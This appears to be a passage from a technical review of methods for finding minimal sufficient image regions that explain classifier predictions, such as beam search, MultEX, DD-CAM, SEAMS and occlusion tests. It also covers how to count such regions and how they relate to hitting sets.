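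The number of classifier runs grows in proportion to the number of pixels, instead of doubling with each additional pixel. Kelly and colleagues report counts for object detectors, which, unlike classifiers, locate and label several things in one picture. For images with ten detected objects, the original ReX needed 2,071 runs with a detector called YOLO, or about 200 per object. A modified version, which handled all the objects at once and kept the first sufficient combination it found at each level, needed 271. The modified version gave less control over which explanation came out, and in one picture the explanation for "person" was a foot.

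### Several explanations from one ranking

Averaging can hide that an image has more than one explanation. In a photograph of a bus with a person in front of it, ReX's scores at first had two distinct peaks, one on each side of the person. After 100 repetitions, the peak at the rear tyre was much higher than the other. Revealing pixels in order of score, highest first, would then give only the rear tyre.

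MultEX, Chockler and colleagues' tool for finding multiple explanations, searches the same kind of ranking for separate peaks. It places a circular "searchlight" at a random position and shows the classifier only the pixels inside. If the top label does not match the full image's label, MultEX enlarges the circle a few times. If that fails, it returns the circle to its original size and moves it towards an area with higher average responsibility. Once the label matches, MultEX rebuilds the explanation from the highest-ranked pixels inside the circle, which removes most of the unnecessary ones.

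After many such searches, the tool selects a group of explanations that overlap by no more than a chosen amount. By default it looks for up to ten explanations. Because it searches within circles, it tends to find compact ones. If an explanation has two parts in opposite corners of the image, the circle must grow to contain both, and by then it may also contain a different explanation.

On Chockler and colleagues' computer, MultEX took about 15 seconds per image and beam search about 10. MultEX's explanations were smaller (about 8% of the image against 14%), but this does not show that its search is better, because the two tools apply different criteria. The running time of beam search depends on the threshold, and it fell to two to three seconds when they lowered the threshold to 0.01.

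### Delta debugging inside the network

Programmers face a similar problem when a large input crashes a program and they want to find a small part of it that still causes the crash. Delta debugging is a standard way to do this. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) applies it to image classifiers, with the predicted label in place of the crash.

Their example has eight units, of which only units 2 and 4 are necessary. The procedure splits the units into halves and discards units 5 to 8, because hiding them doesn't change the label. It cannot discard either half of the remaining four, so it tests smaller pieces and discards unit 1. It starts again with units 2, 3 and 4 and eventually discards unit 3. It stops there because it cannot discard either of the last two. When few units matter, the procedure can discard large groups early. It needs on the order of $M \log M$ tests for $M$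 units in favourable cases and $M^2$ in the worst case.

The units in DD-CAM are inside the network, rather than parts of the photograph. In a convolutional network they are the maps that the last convolutional layer produces, and in a vision transformer they are the representations of the input squares just before the final block. DD-CAM hides a unit by setting it to zero, which avoids having to choose a baseline image but requires access to the inside of the network. It also changes the question, because by the last block of a transformer every square has exchanged information with the others. Keeping the representation of one square is therefore very different from showing the network only that part of the photograph.

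Like backward selection, the procedure guarantees that no single unit can be removed from the set it returns, and it returns one set even if there are others. For networks in which the units contribute independently to the output, such as ResNet-50, Khadka and colleagues use a shortcut that tests each unit once. They state that the guarantee still holds, but this seems to require that no unit counts against the predicted class. Suppose the predicted class leads its only rival by 0.9 points, the sum of a constant 0.1 and contributions of +2 from unit A, −1.5 from unit B and +0.3 from unit C. The shortcut tests A first and keeps it, because removing it would change the lead to −1.1. It then discards B and C. A could now be removed too, because the constant alone gives a lead of 0.1, but the shortcut does not test A again.

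DD-CAM took 1.5 to 1.9 seconds per image on average, depending on the type of network, while gradient heatmap methods such as Grad-CAM took a few hundredths of a second. DD-CAM also produces a heatmap, by combining the selected units and enlarging the result. Khadka and colleagues note that the enlargement can blur locations.

### Adjusting a soft mask by gradient descent

A mask can show pixels partially, with values anywhere between 0 and 1. A computer can then improve the mask in small steps by following the gradient of the classifier's output. This allows much finer masks than a 7 by 7 grid, but it creates two difficulties.

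One problem is that the process can settle on a mask that no small change improves, even though a very different mask would be better. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (2019) introduced I-GOS to make this less likely. I-GOS looks for a small region whose removal lowers the classifier's confidence. At each step, it adds up gradients along a straight line between the image and the baseline, where confidence is already close to 0. The combined gradient is more likely to point towards a good solution than the gradient at the current mask.

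The other difficulty is that a fine mask can disrupt the network without covering what it recognises. According to *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, I-GOS often found masks of this kind. They lowered the confidence when they hid their region, but the region alone was not enough for a confident prediction. Its successor, iGOS++, pursues both goals at once:

$$\min_m \; f(\text{region hidden}) - f(\text{only the region visible}) + \text{penalty}(m).$$

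The penalty favours small, smooth masks and discourages changes in the mask between neighbouring pixels of similar colour. The retrospective compares the methods by gradually revealing pixels in order of importance and averaging the classifier's confidence along the way. iGOS++ raised this average from 66% to 73% at a resolution of 7 by 7, and from 59% to 72% at 28 by 28 and 224 by 224. On the coarse grid, though, the same group found beam search more effective than optimisation.

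SEAMS, from Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, concentrates on sufficiency. It adjusts a mask at the full resolution of the image, together with a budget $\alpha$ that controls how much of the image stays visible. The quantity it minimises is

$$\lVert g(x') - g(x) \rVert^2 + 2\alpha,$$

where $g(x)$ is the output for the original image, such as the class probability, and $g(x')$ is the output for the masked one. The squared difference is an average over random crops, rotations and colour changes of the masked image. Making the mask smaller therefore pays off only as long as the output stays close to the original.

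SEAMS fills the hidden area with a mixture of heavy blur and a copy of the same photograph that has been rotated, swirled and recoloured. The copy is meant to stop the mask from relying on colours and textures that blur would leave behind. Trędowicz and colleagues say that a region is therefore sufficient only with this particular filling.

They tested the method on 100 ImageNet images by keeping the highest-ranked 10% of pixels and filling in the rest with values estimated from neighbouring pixels. The predicted class had an average probability of 73% with 6,000 passes through the network, which took about 49 seconds per image, and 80% with 600 passes, which took about 5 seconds. The longer run did worse on this test because it produced smaller masks, which rank fewer pixels, so the top 10% included some pixels that the mask had not selected. With iGOS++, the average probability was 40%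 after about 22 seconds.

Neither iGOS++ nor SEAMS guarantees that a mask is minimal or that any particular image will reach 90% of its original confidence, so a user has to turn the soft mask into a definite set of pixels and test it. Each run gives one mask. When Trędowicz and colleagues repeated SEAMS with different random seeds on the same image and network, two masks overlapped on about 60% of their combined area. In pictures with several instances of an object, such as a basket of strawberries, the mask tends to cover only one or a few of them. Such a mask is a reasonable indication of what is enough, but it leaves out other instances that might also be enough.

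### Proving sufficiency for learned concepts

*OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) offers a much stronger guarantee, but it applies the abductive standard to "concepts" in a network's last hidden layer instead of to the image. A concept here is whatever makes one artificial neuron respond. The method looks for a prime implicant, which is a minimal set of concepts that guarantees the predicted label whatever values the other concepts take.

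The proof is possible because the final layer of most classifiers only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up. Let $z_q$ be the value of concept $q$ for this image, between 0 and 1. Let $\Delta_{q,k}$ be its weight for the predicted class minus its weight for a rival class $k$, and $\delta_k$ the difference between the constant terms. If only the concepts in $S$ keep their values, the predicted class leads the rival by at least

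$$\Gamma_k(S) = \delta_k + \sum_{q \in S} z_q\,\Delta_{q,k} + \sum_{q \notin S} \min(0, \Delta_{q,k}).$$

The last sum assumes that every other concept takes the value that most favours the rival. If $\Gamma_k(S)$ is positive for every rival, the label is certain.

The search starts with all the concepts and tries removing them one at a time, leaving a concept out only if every lead stays positive. Here, this gives a subset-minimal result because fixing another concept can never lower the guaranteed lead, so the test is monotone even though the network as a whole is not. Different orders of removal can still lead to different sets.

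Such strong guarantees require large sets. Hoarau and colleagues tested the method on a network that distinguishes cats, dogs and birds using 512 concepts in its last hidden layer. The average minimal set contained between 354 and 434 of these concepts, or at least 69%, depending on the rule for choosing which to remove next. The calculation took only 5 to 331 milliseconds because it does not have to rerun the whole network.

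The guarantee also holds only if the concept values have an upper limit. Hoarau and colleagues built their network with such a limit, but many modern networks lack one. To show the result to a user, they trace the selected concepts back to the photograph with gradient-based methods. The proof does not cover this step, and nobody has shown that the highlighted pixels would be sufficient if the rest of the picture were hidden.

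### Comparing the methods

The costs in the table come from different computers and networks, so only large differences mean much.

| Method | Access to the network | What it selects | Sets returned | Minimality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | Outputs, plus a heatmap | Patches | Several, may overlap | Needs a separate check | About 450 runs for seven patches at width 5; 10 seconds per image |
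| Exhaustive search | Outputs, plus a heatmap | Ten highest-ranked patches | All within the ten | Exact | Up to 1,022 runs |
| Backward selection | Outputs only | Any features | Several, never overlapping | No single feature can go | 1,225 runs for a first pass over 49 patches |
| ReX | Top label only | Pixels | One | Approximate | Proportional to the number of pixels |
| MultEX | Outputs only | Pixels | Several, overlap adjustable | Approximate | 15 seconds per image |
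| DD-CAM | Internal values | Internal units | One | No single unit can go | 1.5–1.9 seconds per image |
| iGOS++ | Gradients | Soft mask, coarse to fine | One | None | About 22 seconds per image |
| SEAMS | Gradients | Soft mask over pixels | One per run | None | 5–49 seconds per image |
| OPTIMUS-Prime | Weights and internal values | Concepts | One per order of removal | Proved, for concepts only | 5–331 milliseconds |

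Chockler and colleagues object that beam search is not a true black-box method, because its heatmap requires gradients. They are right about the published version, but the gradients would be easy to avoid. Hiding each of the 49 patches in turn gives a rough heatmap with 49 extra runs of the classifier.

The best method depends on the purpose. For finding a printed letter in the corner of an X-ray, resolution matters most, and a single fine mask may be enough. Studying how a classifier combines evidence requires sets that preserve most of the confidence, are small enough that all their subsets can be tested, and may overlap. A coarse grid with beam search meets these requirements once each result has passed the subset check. However, it cannot resolve anything smaller than a patch, and it searches only the part of the grid that the heatmap ranks highly, so the image may have more explanations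 than it finds.

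## How many sufficient masks does one image have?

The goldfinch photograph had at least three sufficient masks, but the number for any image depends on how much the masks may overlap and how much of the classifier's confidence each must preserve. Published figures for the share of images with more than one sufficient mask range from 11% to 96%, mostly because researchers set these two conditions differently.

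### How many there could be

Sperner's theorem, which limits an image to about 63 trillion explanations on a 7 by 7 grid, rests on a short counting argument. Imagine revealing the 49 patches one at a time, in every possible order. In any one order, each visible set contains the one before it, so at most one of these sets can be a minimal explanation. An explanation with $k$ patches turns up in the orders that begin with those $k$ patches, which are a fraction $1/\binom{49}{k}$ of all orders. Since no order can count for two explanations, the fractions add up to at most 1. The smallest possible fraction is $1/\binom{49}{24}$, so the number of explanations is at most

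$$\binom{49}{24} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{13}.$$

In the all-green image that Chockler and colleagues use to reach this limit, any 24 of the 49 patches form an explanation, which gives 63 trillion explanations. At most two of these can have no patches in common, because two already use 48 patches.

A count of explanations means little unless the permitted overlap is stated with it, because allowing even a small overlap greatly raises the possible number. If every explanation has seven patches, at most seven explanations fit on the grid without sharing any patches. If any two may share one patch, the limit rises to 56, because each explanation contains 21 pairs of patches, the grid has 1,176 pairs, and no pair can belong to two explanations (1,176 / 21 = 56).

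### What beam search finds

Shitole and colleagues found a sufficient mask of at most ten patches, or a fifth of the picture, for 80% of ImageNet images. The true share may be higher, because beam search can overlook a small mask. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* gives the sample as 5,000 images and takes the result as evidence that networks can usually classify a photograph without most of it.

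The number of masks per image is less clear. With VGGNet and a beam width of 15, Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 masks when the masks share no patches and 4.51 when any two may share one patch. A beam width of 3 gives 1.72 and 4.18, so the wider beam finds less than 10% more masks but takes more than twice as long. Jiang and colleagues found higher averages, from 6.8 to 12.6, probably because they kept masks that overlap more.

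However, the group's retrospective reports that only about 30% of images have more than one mask when an overlap of one patch is allowed. The two sets of figures can't describe the same counts. If 70% of images had at most one mask, the most common number would have to be zero or one, but Shitole and colleagues report three at the wider beam. The other 30% would also have to average almost 13 masks to bring the overall average to 4.5.

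Chockler and colleagues reran the published program on 3,923 ImageNet images with VGG19, a version of VGGNet, and allowed no overlap between masks. It found one mask for 83% of the images, two for 12% and three or more for 5%. The average was 1.25, well below the original 1.87. Beam width is unlikely to explain the gap, since it had little effect in the original experiment. The lower figures seem more reliable, because a second group obtained similar ones with the same program.

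### How much the rule matters

The table shows the share of images for which Chockler and colleagues found two or more masks that don't overlap. It includes results from their own tool, MultEX.

| Network | Search | What each mask has to keep | Images with more than one mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Beam search | 90% of the confidence | 17% |
| VGG19 | Beam search | 40% of the confidence | 37% |
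| VGG19 | Beam search | 10% of the confidence | 61% |
| VGG19 | MultEX | Top label | 96% |
| ResNet50 | Beam search | 90% of the confidence | 30% |
| ResNet50 | MultEX | Top label and 90% of the confidence | 48% |
| ResNet50 | MultEX | Top label | 92% |

Lowering the threshold makes the masks smaller, so more of them fit in one image without overlapping. It also allows masks that are hard to accept as explanations. At the 10% threshold, only about 20% of the masks that beam search found on VGG19 still had the original class as the top label.

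MultEX's results also depend on the confidence requirement. On ResNet50, the share of images for which it finds several separate sufficient regions falls from 92% to 48% when each region must keep most of the model's confidence as well as the label. So for about half of the images, MultEX finds several regions that each keep the label, but at most one that also keeps most of the confidence.

At the 90% level on ResNet50, MultEX found several masks for 1,871 images and beam search for 1,166. MultEX may do better here because it can fit a mask closely around a small detail, while beam search has to take whole patches. But beam search found several masks for more images than MultEX did on a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt.

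An early version of Chockler and colleagues' paper reported a much larger gap on VGG19, 96% for MultEX against 11% for beam search. For the beam search figure, they lowered the threshold from its usual 90% to 40% and then discarded every mask that had lost the top label, which left about 80% of the images with no mask. At the usual threshold, beam search finds several masks for 17% of images, so the altered settings made it look worse than it is.

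### Separate masks can show the same thing

Two masks can have no pixels in common and still show the same evidence. Chockler and colleagues illustrate this by cutting a photograph of a dog into thin horizontal strips. One mask shows the odd strips and the other shows the even ones, and both are recognisably the same dog. Patches on a coarse grid are too large to interleave in this way, but neighbouring patches can still show two halves of one wing. A count of separate masks may therefore overstate how many different kinds of evidence a classifier can use.

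In other cases, the additional masks mostly cover something other than the object. Byra and Skibbe (2025), in *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, looked for three masks in turn on each of 752 ImageNet images, using ResNet50. They trained a small network to draw each mask and penalised any overlap with the earlier ones. On average, 68% of the first mask's area lay on the labelled object, compared with 42% for the second and 30% for the third.

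Some of that fall is unavoidable, because the earlier masks have already taken the best parts of the object. But the later masks also show evidence in the surroundings. Byra and Skibbe found five masks for a photograph of a boat from a different image collection, and some of them covered water and sky. In a similar example from Chockler and colleagues, a tennis player's shorts are enough for the label "tennis racket". Someone who stopped at the first mask would probably have concluded that the network was using the object.

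### The way of cutting up the image

A grid divides an image without regard to its content, while other methods draw boundaries where the colour or brightness changes. The choice of method affects which explanations a search can find. *MOXIE* (Chowdhury and Dubey, 2026) compared four ways of cutting medical images into about 100 segments, using 50 images of blood cells and 50 of skin lesions, with a convolutional network trained for each task.

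MOXIE is an evolutionary search that starts with 50 random selections of segments, blacks out the rest of the image in each, and spends 50 rounds recombining and slightly changing the better selections. It scores selections on how close the confidence stays to its original value and how few segments they show. It returns a range of selections, for each of which no other selection it found does better on one criterion without doing worse on the other.

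For a photograph of a skin cancer that the network had classified with confidence 0.99, three of these selections were as follows.

| Segments shown | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 15% | 0.02 |
| 22% | 0.20 |
| 36% | 0.69 |

The larger selections left out some of the segments in the smaller ones and added the surrounding skin and the edge of the image. The network's confidence therefore depended on more than the lesion.

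None of the three would count as sufficient under the ratio definition, which would require a confidence of at least 0.89. MOXIE also discards a selection if another preserves the confidence equally well with fewer segments, even if the two show different parts of the image. Its output helps show how much of an image the network needs, but the number of selections it returns is a poor measure of how many separate sufficient masks exist.

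Chowdhury and Dubey compared MOXIE with LIME, a popular method that scores segments by hiding random combinations of them and fitting a simple model to the results. They showed the network only LIME's five highest-scoring segments. The network's confidence changed by more than 0.9 on 76–80% of the blood-cell images, depending on the segmentation. Five segments out of 100 may be too few for these images, but a user could not tell that from LIME's explanation alone.

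Two of the segmentation methods, Watershed and Felzenszwalb, seemed to give the most compact explanations. Chowdhury and Dubey point out that this may be misleading, because they measured size by counting segments. These two methods can produce segments of very unequal size, so a few segments may still cover a large part of the image. A regular grid avoids this problem because ten patches always cover about a fifth of the image.

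The skin images also show why testing the baseline image is important. The network classified 38 of the 50 as ordinary moles, and it kept nearly all its confidence in that label when only about 1% of the image was visible. It may well classify an almost black picture as a mole whatever the remaining pixels show. If so, the empty set is sufficient, and there is nothing for a mask to explain. Chowdhury and Dubey repeated their comparison without those 38 images, and MOXIE still scored better than LIME on all the remaining 12.

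### From single images to a whole class

Masks for one photograph don't show whether a network relies on the same parts in other photographs of the same class. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* describes a way to find out, by translating masks into the names of parts:

1. People label the parts of a small number of images, such as a bird's head, wings and tail.
2. For each new image, the program finds a similar labelled one, matches the network's internal features between the two, and copies the part names across.
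3. Beam search finds the minimal sufficient explanations of the new image, and the program replaces each region with the name of its part. A mask might become "head, wing and beak".
4. The program picks the combination of parts that is sufficient in the largest number of images, sets those images aside, and repeats the process on the rest.

The result is a list of rules for the class, and each image needs to match only one of them. A bird might be recognisable from its head and wing in some photographs and from its head and tail in others.

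The copied part names were right for an average of 84% of regions across 158 classes, so some rules will contain the wrong part. The translation also loses detail. If one mask shows the tip of a wing and another shows its base, both become "wing" and the two alternatives are counted as one. The program sets an image aside as soon as one rule covers it, so the list doesn't count the alternatives within an image. A long list shows that the sufficient parts vary between photographs, possibly because the birds are facing different ways.

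The rules do not distinguish one class from another. "Head, wing and beak" may be sufficient for many species, because the part names leave out the colours and shapes that the network uses to tell the species apart.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) does something similar with named concepts, which can include an object's surroundings. In its examples, the concept "harbour" is sufficient for the label "ship", and "forest" for "deer". Here too, one image can have several sufficient sets, and different sets account for different groups of images in a class.

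### Showing several masks in one diagram

Shitole and colleagues designed the structured attention graph to show a user several sufficient masks and how each one depends on its patches. The program first chooses three masks, one at a time, trying to minimize their overlap. At each step, it finds each candidate's largest overlap with any mask already chosen, then picks the candidate for which that overlap is smallest.

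These masks form the top row of the graph. Below each mask are all the sets that remain after removing one patch, with the classifier's confidence for each. Each further row removes one more patch. To keep the diagram readable, the program stops following a branch once the confidence falls below 40%.

One of their graphs explains why VGGNet labelled a photograph of a seashore "shopping cart", apparently because of a fence that looks like the side of a cart. The confidence was above 83% with both the fence and its reflection visible, but 52% with only the fence. The reflection was not enough on its own. A heatmap could have marked both areas as important, but it would not have shown that the reflection only helped in combination with the fence.

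Shitole and colleagues tested diagrams called structured attention graphs in an experiment with 60 students, who had to pick which of two partly covered photographs the classifier would label with higher confidence. They randomly divided the students into three groups, one with the graphs and two with different kinds of heatmap. Each student answered ten questions, first without an explanation and then with one.

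The group with graphs averaged 8.6 correct answers, against 5.4 and 5.3 for the other two. According to the retrospective, accuracy without any explanation was 57%, so the heatmaps did not help and may have done slight harm by drawing attention to a single region. Students with graphs were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while students with heatmaps were about equally confident either way.

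The graph had another advantage, because students could click on one of the two covered versions to highlight the sets in the graph that shared patches with it. Shitole and colleagues therefore recruited 40 more students and split them into two groups. One group had the graph without the highlighting, and the other had the highlighting but saw only the top row of masks. Both groups did significantly worse than the students with the complete version, so both features seem to matter. The graph without highlighting still did significantly better than either heatmap, so the clicking can't account for the whole difference.

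This is good evidence that the graphs help with this task, but the task suits them very well. The students had to compare the classifier's confidence on two sets of patches, and the graph lists its confidence on many such sets. The graph did not include the exact sets in the questions, but a student could look for similar ones. The experiment did not test whether the graphs help people notice a classifier's mistakes or decide when to rely on it.

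The experiment also used only ten photographs, and the task was limited to images with multiple explanations. Such images may be a minority, since 83% of the images in Chockler and colleagues' rerun on VGG19 had only one mask when masks could not overlap.

Students also spent about 70% more time with the graphs than with heatmaps. An earlier version without the highlighting took students 140% more time than having no explanation and did not improve their answers. They spent much of that time matching the patches in the question to the patches in the graph.

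## How do occlusion tests tell compositional from disjunctive evidence use?

The structured attention graphs of Shitole and colleagues show how removing patches from a sufficient mask lowers a classifier's confidence in one prediction. Jiang and colleagues used the same step to compare networks. They removed patches from the explanations of 5,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often each network stayed fairly confident.

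### Two ways to use the same evidence

Jiang and colleagues call a classifier compositional if it bases its decision jointly on many patches, so that removing some of them lowers its confidence but may leave the predicted class unchanged. They call it disjunctive if any of several very small combinations of patches is enough to make it confident, as in a logical OR. In some of their disjunctive examples, a few patches give higher confidence than the full image.

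Suppose a photograph shows two goldfinches, one above the other, and the grid has four patches. Patches 1 and 2 show the two halves of the upper bird, and patches 3 and 4 show the two halves of the lower one. Two classifiers label the full photograph "goldfinch", each with confidence 0.95.

| Visible patches | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Any three | 0.80 | 0.95 |
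| 1 and 2, or 3 and 4 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Any other two | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Any one | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Classifier A is compositional. Its confidence depends only on how many patches are visible, and falls with each patch lost. Classifier B is disjunctive because it needs one complete bird, and either bird is enough.

Classifier A's figures are close to what simple addition would produce. The usual scale for adding evidence is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability. On this scale, Classifier A goes from about −2.2 with nothing visible to 2.9 with everything visible. If each patch added the same amount, about 1.3, the confidence would be 0.29 with one patch, 0.59 with two and 0.84 with three. In discussing their results, Jiang and colleagues draw a similar contrast between features that combine like a linear sum and features that combine more like logical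 ANDs and ORs.

In linguistics, an expression is compositional if its meaning depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are put together. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" mean different things because the same words are in a different order. Jiang and colleagues' definition of "compositional" is different, and doesn't require a classifier to recognise parts such as heads and wings or how they are arranged. Classifier A counts as compositional even though it responds only to how many patches are visible. A classifier that accepted a bird only when the head, body and tail were all present and in the right places would be closer to the linguistic sense. But its confidence would drop sharply if one part were missing, so by Jiang and colleagues' measure it would not be compositional at all.

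### Counting the sub-explanations that survive

Jiang and colleagues' procedure, sub-explanation counting, works as follows:

1. Find minimal sufficient explanations of the image with beam search. Jiang and colleagues use a beam width of 5, a 7 by 7 grid and a blurred baseline image.
2. Remove each patch of an explanation in turn, which gives one smaller set for each patch. Run the classifier on each of these sets and calculate its likelihood ratio.
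3. If a set's ratio is at least 50%, remove patches from it in the same way. If the ratio is below 50%, stop following that branch.
4. Count the sets whose ratios are at least 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%.

Classifier A has only one explanation of the goldfinch photograph. Three patches reach only 0.80, which is below the sufficiency threshold of 0.855, so all four are necessary. This explanation has 14 non-empty proper subsets.

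| Patches left | Number of sets | Confidence | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 4 | 0.80 | 84% |
| Two | 6 | 0.60 | 63% |
| One | 4 | 0.30 | 32% |

For Classifier A, 4 of the 14 sub-explanations survive at the 80% level, 4 at 70%, 10 at 60% and 10 at 50%. The counts are cumulative, so they never decrease as the level falls.

Classifier B has two explanations, one consisting of patches 1 and 2 and the other of patches 3 and 4. Removing a patch from either explanation leaves half a bird, with confidence 0.10 and a likelihood ratio of 11%. Every branch stops immediately, and there are no survivors at any of the four levels.

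The test can reveal that Classifier B depends on complete birds because it starts from an explanation, with everything else already hidden. When the test hides patch 1 of the upper bird, the lower bird is not visible to support the classification instead.

A program that follows every branch will reach the same set by several routes, because removing patch 1 and then patch 2 leaves the same patches as removing them in the reverse order. For Classifier A, a tree with a separate node for each route would have 16 surviving nodes (four sets of three patches, and six pairs reached in two ways each), although only ten different sets survive. The figures here count each set once, which fits Jiang and colleagues' definition of a sub-explanation as a subset. They don't mention merging duplicates when they describe the tree. Merging can make a large difference for big explanations, because five patches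 can be removed in 120 orders.

Stopping at 50% saves a lot of computation. With a monotone classifier, the program still finds every set with a ratio of at least 50%, because all the larger sets that contain it also have ratios of at least 50%. Real classifiers are not monotone, so a set below 50% may have a subset above 50%. The program will still find that subset if it can reach it through other sets that stay above 50%.

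The stopping rule also differs from the one Shitole and colleagues used for their diagrams, which stopped a branch at a confidence of 0.40 regardless of the confidence on the full image. If the full-image confidence is 0.60, their rule stops the branch once a third of it is lost, while a 50% ratio lets the branch continue down to 0.30. A ratio is better for comparing networks because their confidence on full images differs.

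The procedure can be slow. On one Nvidia V100 graphics processor, finding all the sub-explanations of an image took Jiang and colleagues an average of 30 seconds for ResNet50 and 765 seconds for a small Swin transformer. For 5,000 images, that comes to less than two days for ResNet50 and more than six weeks for Swin. Swin takes longer because it has far more surviving sub-explanations, and the program has to remove further patches from each one.

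### Why hiding one patch at a time misses alternatives

The simplest occlusion test hides one patch at a time. On the goldfinch photograph, hiding one patch or two gives the following results.

| Hidden patches | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Hiding any single patch lowers Classifier A's confidence to 0.80 and has no effect on Classifier B's. Hiding patches 1 and 3 together damages both birds and lowers Classifier B's confidence to 0.10, while Classifier A's falls only to 0.60. Classifier B therefore uses these patches, though someone who saw only the single-patch results might conclude that it ignores all four or is very robust.

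The choice of patches matters as much as the number. Hiding patches 1 and 2 removes the upper bird but leaves the lower one intact, so Classifier B's prediction is unaffected. If the patches form a square with one bird in each row, covering the top row has no effect, but covering the same area in the left column, which hides part of each bird, destroys the prediction.

Averaging over random choices doesn't solve the problem either. Across all six ways of hiding two patches, Classifier B's confidence is 0.95 in two cases and 0.10 in the other four, so its average of 0.38 is far from any confidence it actually gives. The average also makes Classifier B look more robust than Classifier A when one patch is missing (0.95 against 0.80) and less robust when two are missing (0.38 against 0.60).

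Both kinds of classifier can therefore cope with occlusion, as Jiang and colleagues point out. A compositional classifier loses only part of its confidence, and a disjunctive one falls back on another set of patches, if one is still visible. Jiang and colleagues are unsure which is better. They suggest that relying on a few local features may make a network easier to fool with deliberately altered images, and that a compositional network may more easily give an intermediate confidence when the evidence is incomplete. Disjunctive use might be preferable when a system has to make a firm decision however much of the object is visible. Classifier B does give firm answers, but with patches 1 and 3 hidden it misses two half-visible goldfinches.

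Tests that remove one thing at a time have the same limitation in other settings. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes a text classifier whose decision on one sentence stays the same when any single word is removed, because other words carry the same evidence. In a language model studied in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), switching off one internal unit had almost no effect on the predicted next word, even when the unit's activity tracked a feature that the model used. Training had spread the feature over many units, so a proper test had to remove it from all of them at once. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* notes that methods that erase one concept at a time from an image classifier's internal representation can't identify cases in which changing the prediction requires erasing several concepts together.

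Occlusion tests can also hide larger groups of patches, but the number of groups grows quickly with their size. A 7 by 7 grid has 49 single patches, 1,176 pairs and 18,424 groups of three. Testing pairs is also not enough if the photograph contains three birds and any one of them is enough for the classification, because hiding two birds leaves the third visible. Knowing the sufficient sets makes it possible to work out which groups to hide.

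### Which patches have to go?

Destroying Classifier B's prediction requires hiding part of each bird. The smallest ways to do this are to hide patches 1 and 3, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, or 2 and 4. Each pair is a hitting set of the sufficient sets, meaning that it contains at least one patch from each of them. A hitting set is minimal if no proper subset of it is also a hitting set.

The relation holds for any monotone classifier. Suppose we hide a group of patches $H$. If some sufficient set $N$ contains no patch from $H$, all of $N$ is still visible. Any other visible patches can't reduce the confidence, so the prediction survives. To destroy the prediction, $H$ must therefore contain a patch from every sufficient set. Conversely, suppose $H$ contains a patch from every minimal sufficient explanation. Then none of these explanations is fully visible. Every sufficient set contains a minimal one,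 so the visible patches are not sufficient and the prediction is lost.

Hiding one patch can push a monotone classifier below the sufficiency threshold only if that patch belongs to every minimal sufficient explanation of the image. Hiding a single patch is therefore never enough when two explanations have no patch in common, and hiding two patches is never enough when there are three explanations, no two of which share a patch.

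The relation also works in reverse. From only the four pairs that destroy Classifier B's prediction, we can recover its explanations by finding the minimal sets that contain at least one patch from each pair. The only such sets are patches 1 and 2 together, and patches 3 and 4 together.

Hiding patches "destroys" a prediction when it lowers the confidence below the threshold that defines sufficiency. At the usual 90% threshold, hiding any one patch counts as destroying Classifier A's prediction, although the classifier still labels the photograph "goldfinch" with confidence 0.80. Lowering the threshold to 50% changes the result for Classifier A but not for Classifier B.

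| Classifier and threshold | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal sets whose removal destroys the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A at 90% | All four patches | Any one patch |
| A at 50% | Any two patches | Any three patches |
| B at 90% or 50% | 1 and 2; 3 and 4 | 1 and 3; 1 and 4; 2 and 3; 2 and 4 |

Comparing thresholds this way also shows what sub-explanation counting measures. Lowering the required confidence makes much smaller sets sufficient in a compositional classifier, but it makes no difference in a disjunctive classifier like B until the requirement is so low that almost any set is sufficient.

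The general result comes from formal logic. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proved it for abductive explanations, which guarantee the label whatever values the other features take. Contrastive, or "why not?", explanations are minimal sets of features that can change the prediction when their values change and the rest stay fixed. Each explanation of one kind is a minimal hitting set of the explanations of the other kind. The proof builds on Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on finding faulty components in a system. It applies to any classifier that can be written in logic, monotone or not, because a guarantee that covers all values of the other features still holds when some of those features become known.

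A prediction's minimal sufficient sets can differ in size. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) gives an example with a classifier made of three rules. Features 1 and 2 together are sufficient for its prediction, and so is feature 3 alone. Changing the prediction requires changing feature 3 and either feature 1 or feature 2.

An occlusion test uses one fixed baseline image instead of all possible values, so its version of the relation does depend on monotonicity. Kelly and Chockler prove that for monotone classifiers, every sufficient set of pixels shares at least one pixel with every necessary set. The relation can fail for real image classifiers, as their ladybug photograph shows. ResNet50 labelled a partly masked version of the photograph "eft", although the large group of hidden pixels included none from the set that was sufficient for "ladybug".

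Even for a monotone classifier, the list of explanations has to be complete. Beam search finds only some of them, and a group of patches that includes at least one from every known explanation may include none from an unknown one. If the prediction survives when such a group is hidden, the list is incomplete, because the visible patches must contain an explanation that the search missed.

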